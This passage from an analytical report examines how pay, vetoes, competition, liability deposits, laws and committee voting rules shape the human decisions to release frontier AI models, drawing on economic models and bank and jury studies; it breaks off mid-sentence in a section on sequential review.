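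Experts with better reputations are more cautious if a failure hurts them more and their gain from a success doesn't grow enough to make up for it. If an expert's gain from a success (G) is 1 and her loss from a failure (L) is 9, she needs a 90 per cent chance of success to break even. If successes helped well-known experts more instead, they might take more risks than others.

The timing of the bonus also matters. If the first expert received her 4 points on launch day and kept them even after a disaster, she would need only a 25 per cent chance of success to support the launch. A company that insists on giving its safety lead a bonus would distort her advice less by paying it a year after launch, and only if the model had caused no serious harm.

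These percentages are low for an AI release, where even a 5 per cent chance of serious harm may be too high. With no bonus and a 95 per cent chance of success, the expert would advise against release only if a failure would hurt her reputation more than 19 times as much as a success would help it. Such a gap is plausible for a safety lead, since few people will praise her for approving a model that then causes no trouble. But the theory assumes that cautious advice never damages a reputation. A safety lead who stops a release may look foolish if a rival launches a similar model without harm. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest ways to test their predictions but report no tests.

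### What is known about pay

Published safety frameworks contain little about how companies pay safety staff. OpenAI's rules on the Safety Advisory Group cover appointments and terms of office, but not pay. Listed US companies generally have to publish pay only for their top few executives, so their filings may not cover safety staff either. Neither source would usually show whether a safety lead gets a launch bonus, how much of her wealth is in company shares or when she can sell them. An outsider who can't get answers from the company should analyze the release decision both with and without these incentives.

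Researchers know more about banks, where a chief risk officer has a job somewhat like a safety lead's. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies that held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each bank and year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

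- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better profits. Comparing each bank with itself across the years from 1995 to 2010, they found that a typical increase in the index (one standard deviation) was followed by falls about 13 per cent smaller the next year.

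Pay was only part of the index. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, and neither had a statistically significant link with risk once they compared each bank with itself over time. They often had to estimate the officer's pay, because the officer was among the five best paid in only about a fifth of cases. Their pay measure leaves out shares and options, so the study doesn't show how equity affects a risk officer's judgement.

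Ellul and Yerramilli's results could mean that strong risk managers restrain traders, or that banks that become more cautious both take fewer risks and strengthen risk management. To separate these explanations, they used the changes that other banks of similar size made to their risk management between 1998 and 2000, around the time of the Russian financial crisis. They assumed that these changes could affect a bank's later risk only through its own risk management. The link between stronger risk management and lower risk remained, which makes the first explanation more plausible. But banks of similar size may share other pressures, and Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are partly right.

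After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. It found no significant effect on risk from either requirement, though one test gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) also found that setting up a risk committee doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average, but argues that such committees can be valuable for other reasons.

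The studies are compatible, because the later two mostly tested whether a post or committee existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured its standing and expertise. An AI company that appoints a safety lead because a law requires it may therefore see little change. The evidence from banks doesn't show that paying the lead more would make releases safer.

### Who gets a job with a veto

Giving a post a veto may change who gets it. A chief executive can tolerate a stubborn adviser because he can ignore her advice. If she could stop a launch, he might prefer someone more compliant, and the interviews might favor people who dislike conflict with him. The company would then have replaced a perceptive adviser with an approver who seldom finds a reason to use the veto.

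Suppose the adviser notices 90 per cent of dangerous releases and persuades the chief executive to stop 60 per cent of those, so she prevents 54 per cent of all dangerous releases. The more compliant approver, who has a veto, notices only half of the dangerous releases but stops every one she notices, so she prevents 50 per cent. In this example, the veto makes the company slightly less safe. If the adviser could persuade the chief executive only half the time, she would prevent 45 per cent and the veto would be better.

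Leaders face a similar choice even without a veto. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult one or two advisers. One shares most of the leader's views but has poor information, or information that overlaps with the leader's own. The other is more biased but better informed or more independent. Consulting both isn't always worth even a little extra effort, so the leader may have to choose between the adviser with closer views and the one who adds more information. A chief executive who thinks his safety lead is biased might still keep her because she finds problems he would miss.

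A veto can also attract independent people, which counts against the argument about selection. A respected researcher may turn down a job in which others can ignore her, but accept one in which she can stop a release. The argument is also much weaker if someone other than the chief executive appoints the veto holder. A board that wanted a strict approver could choose one, although it might still rely on the chief executive's list of candidates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, but the company's leadership can still select for compliance each year when the members' terms end. An outsider comparing two procedures should therefore ask who would probably hold the post under each, and whether that person would notice a dangerous release.

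## How to test incentives that come from outside the company

The effect of outside pressure on a release depends on who inside the company feels that pressure and how strongly. It can come from regulators who fine the company, customers who leave or rivals who overtake it.

Suppose a regulator would fine the imaginary company €600 million if its new model caused serious harm. The commercial lead might then lose his bonus, which would raise his loss in that case from 50 points to 55. His acceptance threshold would fall from 0.24 to about 0.22, still far above the estimated 0.05 probability of serious harm. He would refuse the release only if his loss rose above 240 points. The safety lead might lose nothing, and she already refuses the release. The fine would therefore change neither lead's decision. It would matter more to a chief executive who decided alone, because he answers to the board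 for the company's money.

### Rivals

Competition usually affects the commercial lead first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A company that goes faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each one counts only its own loss.

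In this model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a company values money that arrives a month later. κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule slowed all three companies equally, none would fall behind, and a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough. (Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

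The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if companies race, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and 69 months under the common rule, with a 6 per cent probability.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ to make the companies race at that speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. If racing carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, and a racing company accepts a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7 per cent. The model is about the speed of research, so it applies to a release decision only to the extent that releasing late makes a company lose its lead.

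Gan treats each company as a single decision-maker. If a safety lead can refuse a release, the company may delay it for a much smaller reduction in danger, depending on which consequences she considers. Gan calculated the figures below for whole companies, but they also apply to individual approvers with the same concerns.

| What the approver counts | Smallest reduction in danger that justifies a month's delay |
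|---|---|
| Her own company's losses and the prize | 8.3 per cent |
| All three companies' losses and the prize | 2.75 per cent |
| Her own company's losses but not the prize | 0.75 per cent |
| All three companies' losses but not the prize | 0.25 per cent |

Suppose another month of testing would reduce the danger by 2 per cent. A commercial lead who counts the prize and only his own company's losses wants to launch now. A safety lead who counts everyone's losses but owns a lot of company shares might agree with him. If she had no stake in the prize, she would insist on the extra month. Competition can therefore increase the pressure on a company to launch without changing the decision of a safety lead who has no such stake, and if she has a veto, the company waits.

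In Gan's main example, one company slowing down alone still reduces the risk, although her colleagues may tell her that waiting is pointless because a rival will go ahead. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is about 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves. But with a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

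*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, safety advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of a company's top speed of AI development. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Both can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety.

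Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Pacing can last only if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies would get by racing together. If λ is greater than (1 − g) × α, racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between the two limits, the companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

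Suppose α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. Pacing can then last only if the hazard is at least 0.1, and racing can't last if it is above 0.2. At a constant hazard of 0.15, or about a 14 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing, either outcome is possible. Each company can keep to the slower pace because it expects the other to race if it speeds up.

A safety lead's veto can weaken that threat. If she would never agree to speed up, a rival that raced alone would gain 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in yearly profit growth for a hazard of 0.15, so it would race. If she would lift her veto once the rival broke away, both companies would end up racing, and the rival would gain only 0.1 for the same hazard, so it would do better to keep pacing. When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.2, a veto she would lift in response to a rival therefore restrains that rival better than an unconditional one. Above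 0.2, the rival wouldn't gain from racing even if she never responded.

The rival must also be able to see what her company is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a new model stays secret for a fixed period before release. If that period is six months and g is 0.5, a company can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Longer secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. A veto that covers releases but not training will therefore do little to reassure a rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy.

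### Liability and deposits

A company might be more careful if it had to pay for the harm it caused. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a large shared disaster may not deter it at all. The paper models two players racing to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to release it pays a cost, I, and gets its whole value, V. With probability p the AGI is unsafe, and each player loses D, whichever one released it.

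The player that releases first can expect

(1 − p) × V − p × D − I,

while the one that waits can expect −p × D. Because p × D appears in both, it cancels out, and a player prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I / (1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.2, D is 100, I is 10 and V is 30. Going first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. The company therefore releases the AGI even though it expects a loss. Doubling D would make both options 20 points worse, so the choice would not change.

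A penalty that only the releasing company pays doesn't cancel out. If that company also loses a deposit, L, when its AGI is unsafe, it goes first only if V is greater than

(I + p × L) / (1 − p).

Someone who counted both players' losses would want V to exceed (I + 2 × p × D) / (1 − p), which is 62.5 in the example. The two thresholds are equal when L is 2D, or 200. A smaller deposit can still work. With V at 30, for example, any deposit above 70 makes the company prefer to wait.

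Tan proposes that a company deposit money with an independent custodian before releasing an AGI, and forfeit it if the company releases the AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The company has to deposit the money before release because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed the company and the courts.

Tan's formula doesn't quite match this proposal, because in the formula the company loses the deposit only with probability p. If the company were certain to lose the deposit by releasing without a certificate, its threshold would be (I + L) / (1 − p), and a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a deposit of 200 in Tan's formula. The certifier would then have something close to a veto, because releasing without its approval would cost the company the whole deposit. An outsider would have to ask who pays the certifier and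 who can replace it, as with any approver inside the company.

Tan concedes that no company could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks deposits suit severe but survivable harms better. He also considers making the winner share the prize. If the winner had to give its rival 40 per cent, the threshold in the example would again be 62.5, because the company that came second would still get part of the prize.

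The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to release its own AGI. If the chance were only 25 per cent, waiting would be worth −5 instead of −20, and the company would wait even without a deposit. A chief executive can therefore make his own company's release look more reasonable by exaggerating how close a rival is to launching.

A safety lead may see the choice differently from the company. Suppose she would lose the same 100 points in a catastrophe, but gets no share of V and pays none of I or the deposit. If the rival is certain to release an equally dangerous AGI, she expects to lose 20 points whether her company releases or waits, with or without the deposit. If she thinks the rival's AGI has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, she expects to lose 30 points by waiting, so she favours release. Tan calls this extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". It grows with D, so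 the people who fear a catastrophe most may be the keenest to release first if they trust their own company more than its rivals. If she consents for this reason, only the commercial lead's refusal could stop the release, and a deposit that reduces his pay might work.

### Customers and investors

Customers can give a company a commercial reason to make its models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it in their products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot could give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and they and the provider can both pay for extra safety training.

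The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. If the training costs 5 points and saves the agencies 10, a provider that can collect only 40 per cent of the savings would get back 4, so it doesn't pay for the training.

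Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't make the model safer. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and everyone spends the same on safety as before. New liability can increase safety spending if training would prevent most of the accidents it covers. A minimum safety standard can also help, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market or make the agencies stop using AI.

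The commercial lead has the most reason of anyone at the provider to care about fees. Customers who will pay more for a safer model give him a reason to fund safeguards, and those safeguards might bring p below the safety lead's threshold. But Tsoy's theory leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency that has a reason to pay for better legal advice still has little reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the model to attack a hospital.

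Customers also want access. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations. Customers still waiting will probably complain to sales staff, which gives the commercial lead more reason to propose a wide release but doesn't change what the safety lead will accept. The restricted release also becomes harder to withdraw, because customers with access may have built products that depend on the model.

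Investors have no vote on a release, so they influence it through the board and the chief executive. A planned share listing pressures a chief executive who wants to show investors a new model first. Suppose he decides alone and has the commercial lead's original payoffs, with B at 10, H at 50 and F at −2. If the listing lowers F, his fallback, to −6, his threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.32. But an accident just before the listing could also ruin the sale. If that raises H to 100 while F stays at −6, his threshold falls to 0.16, and the listing has made him more cautious overall. An outsider who hears that a company is preparing to list should ask how much an accident would harm the chief executive, as well as how much a delay would.

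### Public and staff reaction

Public criticism has the most effect on people whose names the public knows. Journalists and legislators may question a chief executive about a release, but few outsiders know who the safety lead is. Criticism can change the decision directly if the chief executive decides alone, but it usually makes no difference if the safety lead has a veto and is already refusing to approve the release.

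Staff can make the same criticism more damaging to the company by leaving. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The statement asked for government action, so it didn't commit signatories to oppose any release by their own employers. But a chief executive might still take a long list of names from his own company as a sign that overruling the safety lead would cause more than one resignation.

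### Laws in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, as in the earlier example. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules even if nobody is harmed. A fine changes the company's payoff, but it changes an approver's payoff only if some of the loss or blame reaches that person.

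The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It isn't an approver, since the company doesn't need its permission to launch. But this power may make a cautious approver more willing to accept a release, because the commercial lead could no longer keep a dangerous model running by refusing to withdraw it. The cautious approver would get little reassurance from this power if the company plans to publish the weights.

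Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing the most serious risks, to give the people responsible enough resources, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The Code doesn't require a second person to approve a release, so a company can comply while its chief executive remains the only approver. The Code can still make a safety lead's existing veto more effective if it leads the company to give her the staff and information to use it.

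California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $200 million that a delay cost in the earlier example. But the law makes the company's published procedure legally binding, so if the framework says that the safety lead must approve each release, ignoring her refusal is a violation. The company can avoid this by changing the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which changes the payoffs for staff who are considering speaking out.

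New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Until then, it affects release decisions only through what companies expect to happen once it is in force. Like California's law, it changes companies' payoffs but doesn't require a state official to approve releases.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order providing for government review of powerful models before release. The review lasts 30 days, down from 90 in a draft that the industry objected to, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The right to review a model doesn't let the government block its release. But if the company waits for the review to finish, the fallback changes for those 30 days, because refusing to launch immediately no longer causes a delay. The safety lead can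 use the time for more tests without being blamed for a late launch. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, which may mean they didn't expect it to prevent many releases.

### The White House accord and audits

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's summary, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish the audits.

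The accord therefore leaves the fallback unchanged and changes payoffs only if breaking a public promise would damage a company or its leaders. It doesn't require approval from the auditor or the committee before a release. A company could let its committee refuse a release, but it could also just let the committee read the audit afterwards.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much by getting ahead. If every company in the model used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if companies didn't respond by raising the share they use to make models more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. With 25 per cent used for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent.

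Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An audit could change a release decision by changing an approver's estimate of p, if the approver sees the audit before deciding. If the chief executive decides alone, the effect also depends on whether the auditor reports to him or to a board that could reverse his decision.

### Which outside incentives reach the deciding party

In this table, the company releases the model only if both leads agree, unless the last column describes a different rule.

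| Incentive | Person reached | What it changes | When it changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's release of an equally dangerous model | Both leads | Fallback | The safety lead was refusing and now thinks that waiting would prevent little harm |
| A common rule on speed | Mainly the commercial lead | Fallback | Fear of falling behind was his reason for opposing a delay, and his consent to the delay is needed |
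| A deposit that the company forfeits without a safety certificate | The commercial lead or chief executive, and the certifier | Payoff; nearly adds an approver | The certifier refuses, and the person who would bear the loss can stop the release |
| Customers who pay more for safety | Commercial lead | Payoff | He funds safeguards that bring p below the safety lead's threshold |
| Customers who want access | Commercial lead | Payoff | He offers the safety lead something she values, or puts enough pressure on her |
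| A planned share listing | Chief executive and board | Payoff and fallback | The chief executive decides alone or can override a refusal |
| An EU fine | Chief executive, and anyone whose pay or job depends on it | Payoff | That person wanted the release and can stop it |
| California's protection for employees | Safety lead and other staff | Payoff from speaking out | Fear of punishment was keeping them quiet, and the chief executive wants to avoid a public objection |
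| A 30-day government review | Both leads | Fallback | The company waits, and tests during the review change an approver's mind |
| The White House accord | Auditor and board committee | Evidence; an approver only if the company chooses | The deciding party sees the audit in time, or the company lets the committee refuse a release |
| Public criticism or staff departures | Chief executive | Payoff | He decides alone and expects them to cost more than a delay |

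## How to allow for what reviewers know and how they vote

An incentive can reach the right person and still not work as intended if she misjudges the model or has a reason not to vote on her own judgement. Most of the earlier examples assumed that all approvers shared one estimate of the probability of harm. In a real company, each approver sees only part of the evidence, and her best vote may depend on how the others will vote. From here on, "reviewers" means approvers who judge whether a model is safe enough.

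### What a second signature adds

A reviewer can refuse a safe model or pass an unsafe one, and a rule that prevents one mistake tends to cause more of the other. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who make both kinds of mistake: a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve it.

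Suppose each reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Signatures needed | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| All of three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |

Requiring approval from any two of three reviewers is better on both counts than relying on one, but the company has to pay for two more reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given what each evaluation costs.

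The value of a second signature also depends on how many proposals are unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, a company with one reviewer releases 855 safe models and 10 unsafe ones. If two reviewers must both sign, it releases about 770 safe models and 2 unsafe ones. The second signature prevents 8 unsafe releases and blocks about 85 more safe ones, so it is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about 11 times as much damage as refusing a safe model. In the main example, compared with the fallback, the safety lead would lose 98 points from a harmful release and gain 2 from a harmless one, a ratio of 49. The commercial lead's ratio is about 3. The safety lead would therefore want the second reviewer and the commercial lead would not, even if they agreed about how accurate reviewers are.

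All of this assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same evaluation and always err together, they pass 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the same as one reviewer alone. If they err together in half of all cases and independently in the rest, they pass 12 per cent of unsafe models, three times as many as two independent reviewers would. Several executives who read the same report from the same testing team are probably closer to one reviewer than to several, so an outsider learns more from counting separate investigations than from counting signatures.

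### A bank that required a second signature

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, measured the effect of requiring a second approval for some loans at a large European bank. Loan officers could grant mortgages on their own if the applicant's hard information, such as a credit rating, met a cutoff for safety. Otherwise, a risk manager also had to approve the loan.

Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, so a sharp difference in their default rates would probably come from the risk managers. The bank also moved the cutoff during the period, which let Berg compare similar applicants with and without the second review. Risk managers' involvement reduced defaults by more than half.

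The risk managers needed only a modest ability to tell good loans from bad to achieve this. When only a few loans in a hundred are bad, a second reviewer halves the default rate by passing bad loans half as often as good ones, for example 45 per cent of the bad and 90 per cent of the good. Some of the effect may also have come from loan officers who gathered better information or dropped weak applications because they knew a risk manager would look, which an AI company would also welcome.

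The result is stronger evidence for a veto than the studies of whole banks described earlier, because these risk managers had to approve individual loans. But the comparison covers only borrowers near one bank's cutoff, and a lower default rate doesn't show how many good borrowers the bank turned away. Banks also make thousands of similar loans and find out within a few years which ones failed, so risk managers can learn from their mistakes. A safety lead may review only a few major models a year, and the worst harms may never have happened before.

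### Why a reviewer may vote against her own evidence

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each reviewer passes a fixed share of projects, but real reviewers may change how they vote when the rule changes. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this in juries, where lawyers have often assumed that a unanimous rule protects innocent defendants.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer studies it privately and gets a good or bad signal, which is correct 80 per cent of the time. The reviewers all have an acceptance threshold of 0.24, must all approve, and vote without discussing what they found.

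A reviewer with a bad signal puts the risk at 0.8 if she considers only her own evidence, so she would refuse. But her vote makes a difference only if everyone else approves, because otherwise the model stays unreleased. So she should estimate the risk assuming that they all approve. If the others approve only when their signals are good, she can infer from their approval that their signals were good.

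With two reviewers, her bad signal and her colleague's good one cancel out. The risk is 0.5, and she refuses. With three, she has to weigh one bad signal against two good ones. An unsafe model produces that combination with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and a safe one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The risk is

0.032 / (0.032 + 0.128) = 0.2,

which is below her threshold. She approves a model that her own evidence suggests is unsafe.

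Reviewers can't all approve every time they get a bad signal, because their approvals would then contain no information and a reviewer with a bad signal would have no reason to trust them. In equilibrium, a reviewer with a bad signal approves just often enough to make other reviewers with bad signals indifferent between approving and refusing. The table shows how the results change with the number of reviewers.

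| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Chance of approving on a bad signal | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Unsafe and safe models released if everyone followed their signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 64% | 4% and 64% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.2% | 52% | 0.8% and 51% |
| 12 | 68% | 2.8% | 45% | Almost 0% and 7% |

Going from three reviewers to twelve more than doubles the share of unsafe models released, and the company still refuses to release more than half of the safe ones. This agrees with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that unanimity can lead to many mistakes of both kinds and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

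If seven approvals out of twelve were enough, a reviewer's vote would matter only when exactly six of the other eleven approved. The signals of those eleven would then almost cancel out, so she would do best to follow her own signal. The company would release 98 per cent of safe models and 0.4 per cent of unsafe ones.

A reviewer who reasons like this approves because she thinks a stricter colleague would have refused if there were a real problem, not because she is lazy or frightened. Personal blame for signing would make her less willing to sign, as it did with the neighbours in Dal Bó's example. An outsider can ask reviewers whether they would approve the model if they were deciding alone.

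### Talking before the vote

Jurors and executives usually talk before they vote, but the example doesn't let them. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect people's willingness to talk, and that he doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people had thought.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) adds two features of real trials to the theory: limited communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Coughlan found general conditions under which either feature makes it best for jurors to vote as they believe. Under those conditions, unanimity does better than any other rule.

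Discussion helps reviewers get the outcome they prefer, but that outcome may include more dangerous releases. In the example with three reviewers, discussion would let each of them see all three signals. With two good signals and one bad, the risk is 0.2 and everyone approves. With one good and two bad, it is 0.8 and everyone refuses. The company then releases about 90 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, compared with 1.2 per cent of unsafe ones without discussion. All three reviewers still prefer the result with discussion, because people with a threshold of 0.24 care a good deal about not blocking safe models.

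A reviewer's vote depends partly on what follows a refusal. In many criminal trials, one juror who holds out for acquittal causes a mistrial, and the defendant may be tried again. Suppose a reviewer loses 76 points if an unsafe model is released and 24 if a safe one is refused, which gives the same threshold of 0.24. If the model has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, she loses 15.2 points on average by approving and 19.2 by refusing, so she approves. If her refusal instead led to another round of tests that lost her 5 points and settled the question, she would refuse. A company can therefore get more honest votes by following a refusal with further testing.

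Discussion works less well when thresholds differ. Suppose two of the three reviewers are from the product team and have thresholds of 0.24, while the third is the safety lead, with a threshold of 0.02. If all three signals are good, the risk is about 0.015 and all three reviewers approve. If two are good and one is bad, the risk is 0.2 and only the safety lead refuses.

A product reviewer with a bad signal can work out that his report matters only if the other two reviewers have good ones. In that case he wants the release but a more cautious colleague would stop it, so he reports a good signal. She knows this and gives his report little weight. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, credit Coughlan with showing that honest discussion can be impossible in the classical model. They show that it can be possible in a richer model, where what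 a signal means depends partly on whether it is consistent with the others, and different sets of evidence can lead to about the same estimate. A reviewer's report may then also matter when a lie wouldn't help him, so he may do better to tell the truth even though he might later disagree with his colleagues about the decision.

### Laboratory tests of the theory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested these predictions with groups of three and six people. Each person privately saw a ball drawn from one of two jars, and the ball's colour indicated the correct jar 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted on which jar had been used, with one jar standing for guilt and the other for innocence.

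Under unanimity and without discussion, the theory predicts that 31 per cent of people with an "innocent" ball will vote to convict in groups of three, and 65 per cent in groups of six. The observed figures were about 36 and 48 per cent. Many people voted against their own evidence, and more often in the larger groups, though the increase was smaller than predicted.

But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. The shortfall in groups of six helps to explain this. If 65 per cent of people with an "innocent" ball voted to convict, along with everyone with a "guilty" ball, a group of six would convict about 19 per cent of innocent defendants. If only 48 per cent of those with an "innocent" ball voted to convict, the figure would be about 7 per cent. A modest difference in how individuals vote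 has a large effect because a conviction needs all six votes.

The subjects knew exactly how accurate their signals were, but nobody in a company knows this. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, left the probabilities out of their experiment and found that people still voted strategically, much as in earlier studies, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on explicit calculation.

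Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how discussion before a vote affects group decisions. Groups of nine voted under a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity rule. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions, in the direction theory predicted. With discussion, the differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule. People mostly told the truth about their evidence, even in groups whose members wanted different outcomes.

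Overall, the experiments give little support for abolishing unanimous approval. They suggest it is most worrying when reviewers sign separately, without meeting, and each assumes that someone else has checked. But honest discussion may be easier among strangers in a laboratory than among executives who have spent months preparing a launch.

### When the proposer chooses the tests

Reviewers can also vote honestly on evidence that the commercial lead selected to win their votes. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) extends the agenda-setter model by letting the proposer design a test as well as a proposal. The proposer can't hide or falsify the result but chooses what the test can reveal.

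The status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The approver's ideal depends on facts that neither of them knows yet. If her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from her ideal, she accepts any proposal up to twice her expected ideal, given the evidence.

Suppose her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, so its average is 0. A negative ideal could mean that she wants to restrict the company's existing model too. Without a test, she accepts nothing above 0.

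If a thorough test showed the reviewer exactly where her ideal lay, the proposer would do best to propose 2/3 before knowing the result. She would accept if her ideal was at least 1/3, which happens a third of the time. He does better with a crude test that shows only whether her ideal is above or below −1/3. If it is above, her ideal is 1/3 on average, so she accepts the same proposal, which happens two-thirds of the time.

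The approver gains nothing from the crude test on average, because when it favours the proposal, accepting leaves her exactly as well off as the status quo. A safety lead might face something similar if the product team tested a model only for its most extreme dangers. A pass would rightly make her less worried, but it wouldn't distinguish mildly unsuitable models from excellent ones, so she would approve a wider release than she would want for many of the models that pass.

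Kim and colleagues find that the proposer reveals nothing if the approver is certain to want at least some movement in his direction. Testing helps him when the two are likely to disagree sharply. So if the product team proposes a new evaluation just after the safety lead objects, it may be informative and still be designed to win her approval. An outsider should ask who set the pass mark and whether the safety lead could order a more detailed test. The theory assumes that the approver can't investigate for herself, so it overstates the proposer's advantage when she has her own testers.

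### Review in sequence

Many companies review a model in stages. A tester writes the first report, a committee comments on it, and an executive signs. Each reviewer sees the previous conclusion and may defer to it, so several reviews can amount to only one independent judgment.

Suppose the first report is correct 90 per cent of the time and the next reviewer's own evidence is correct 80 per cent of the time. If her evidence contradicts the report, the probability that the report is right is

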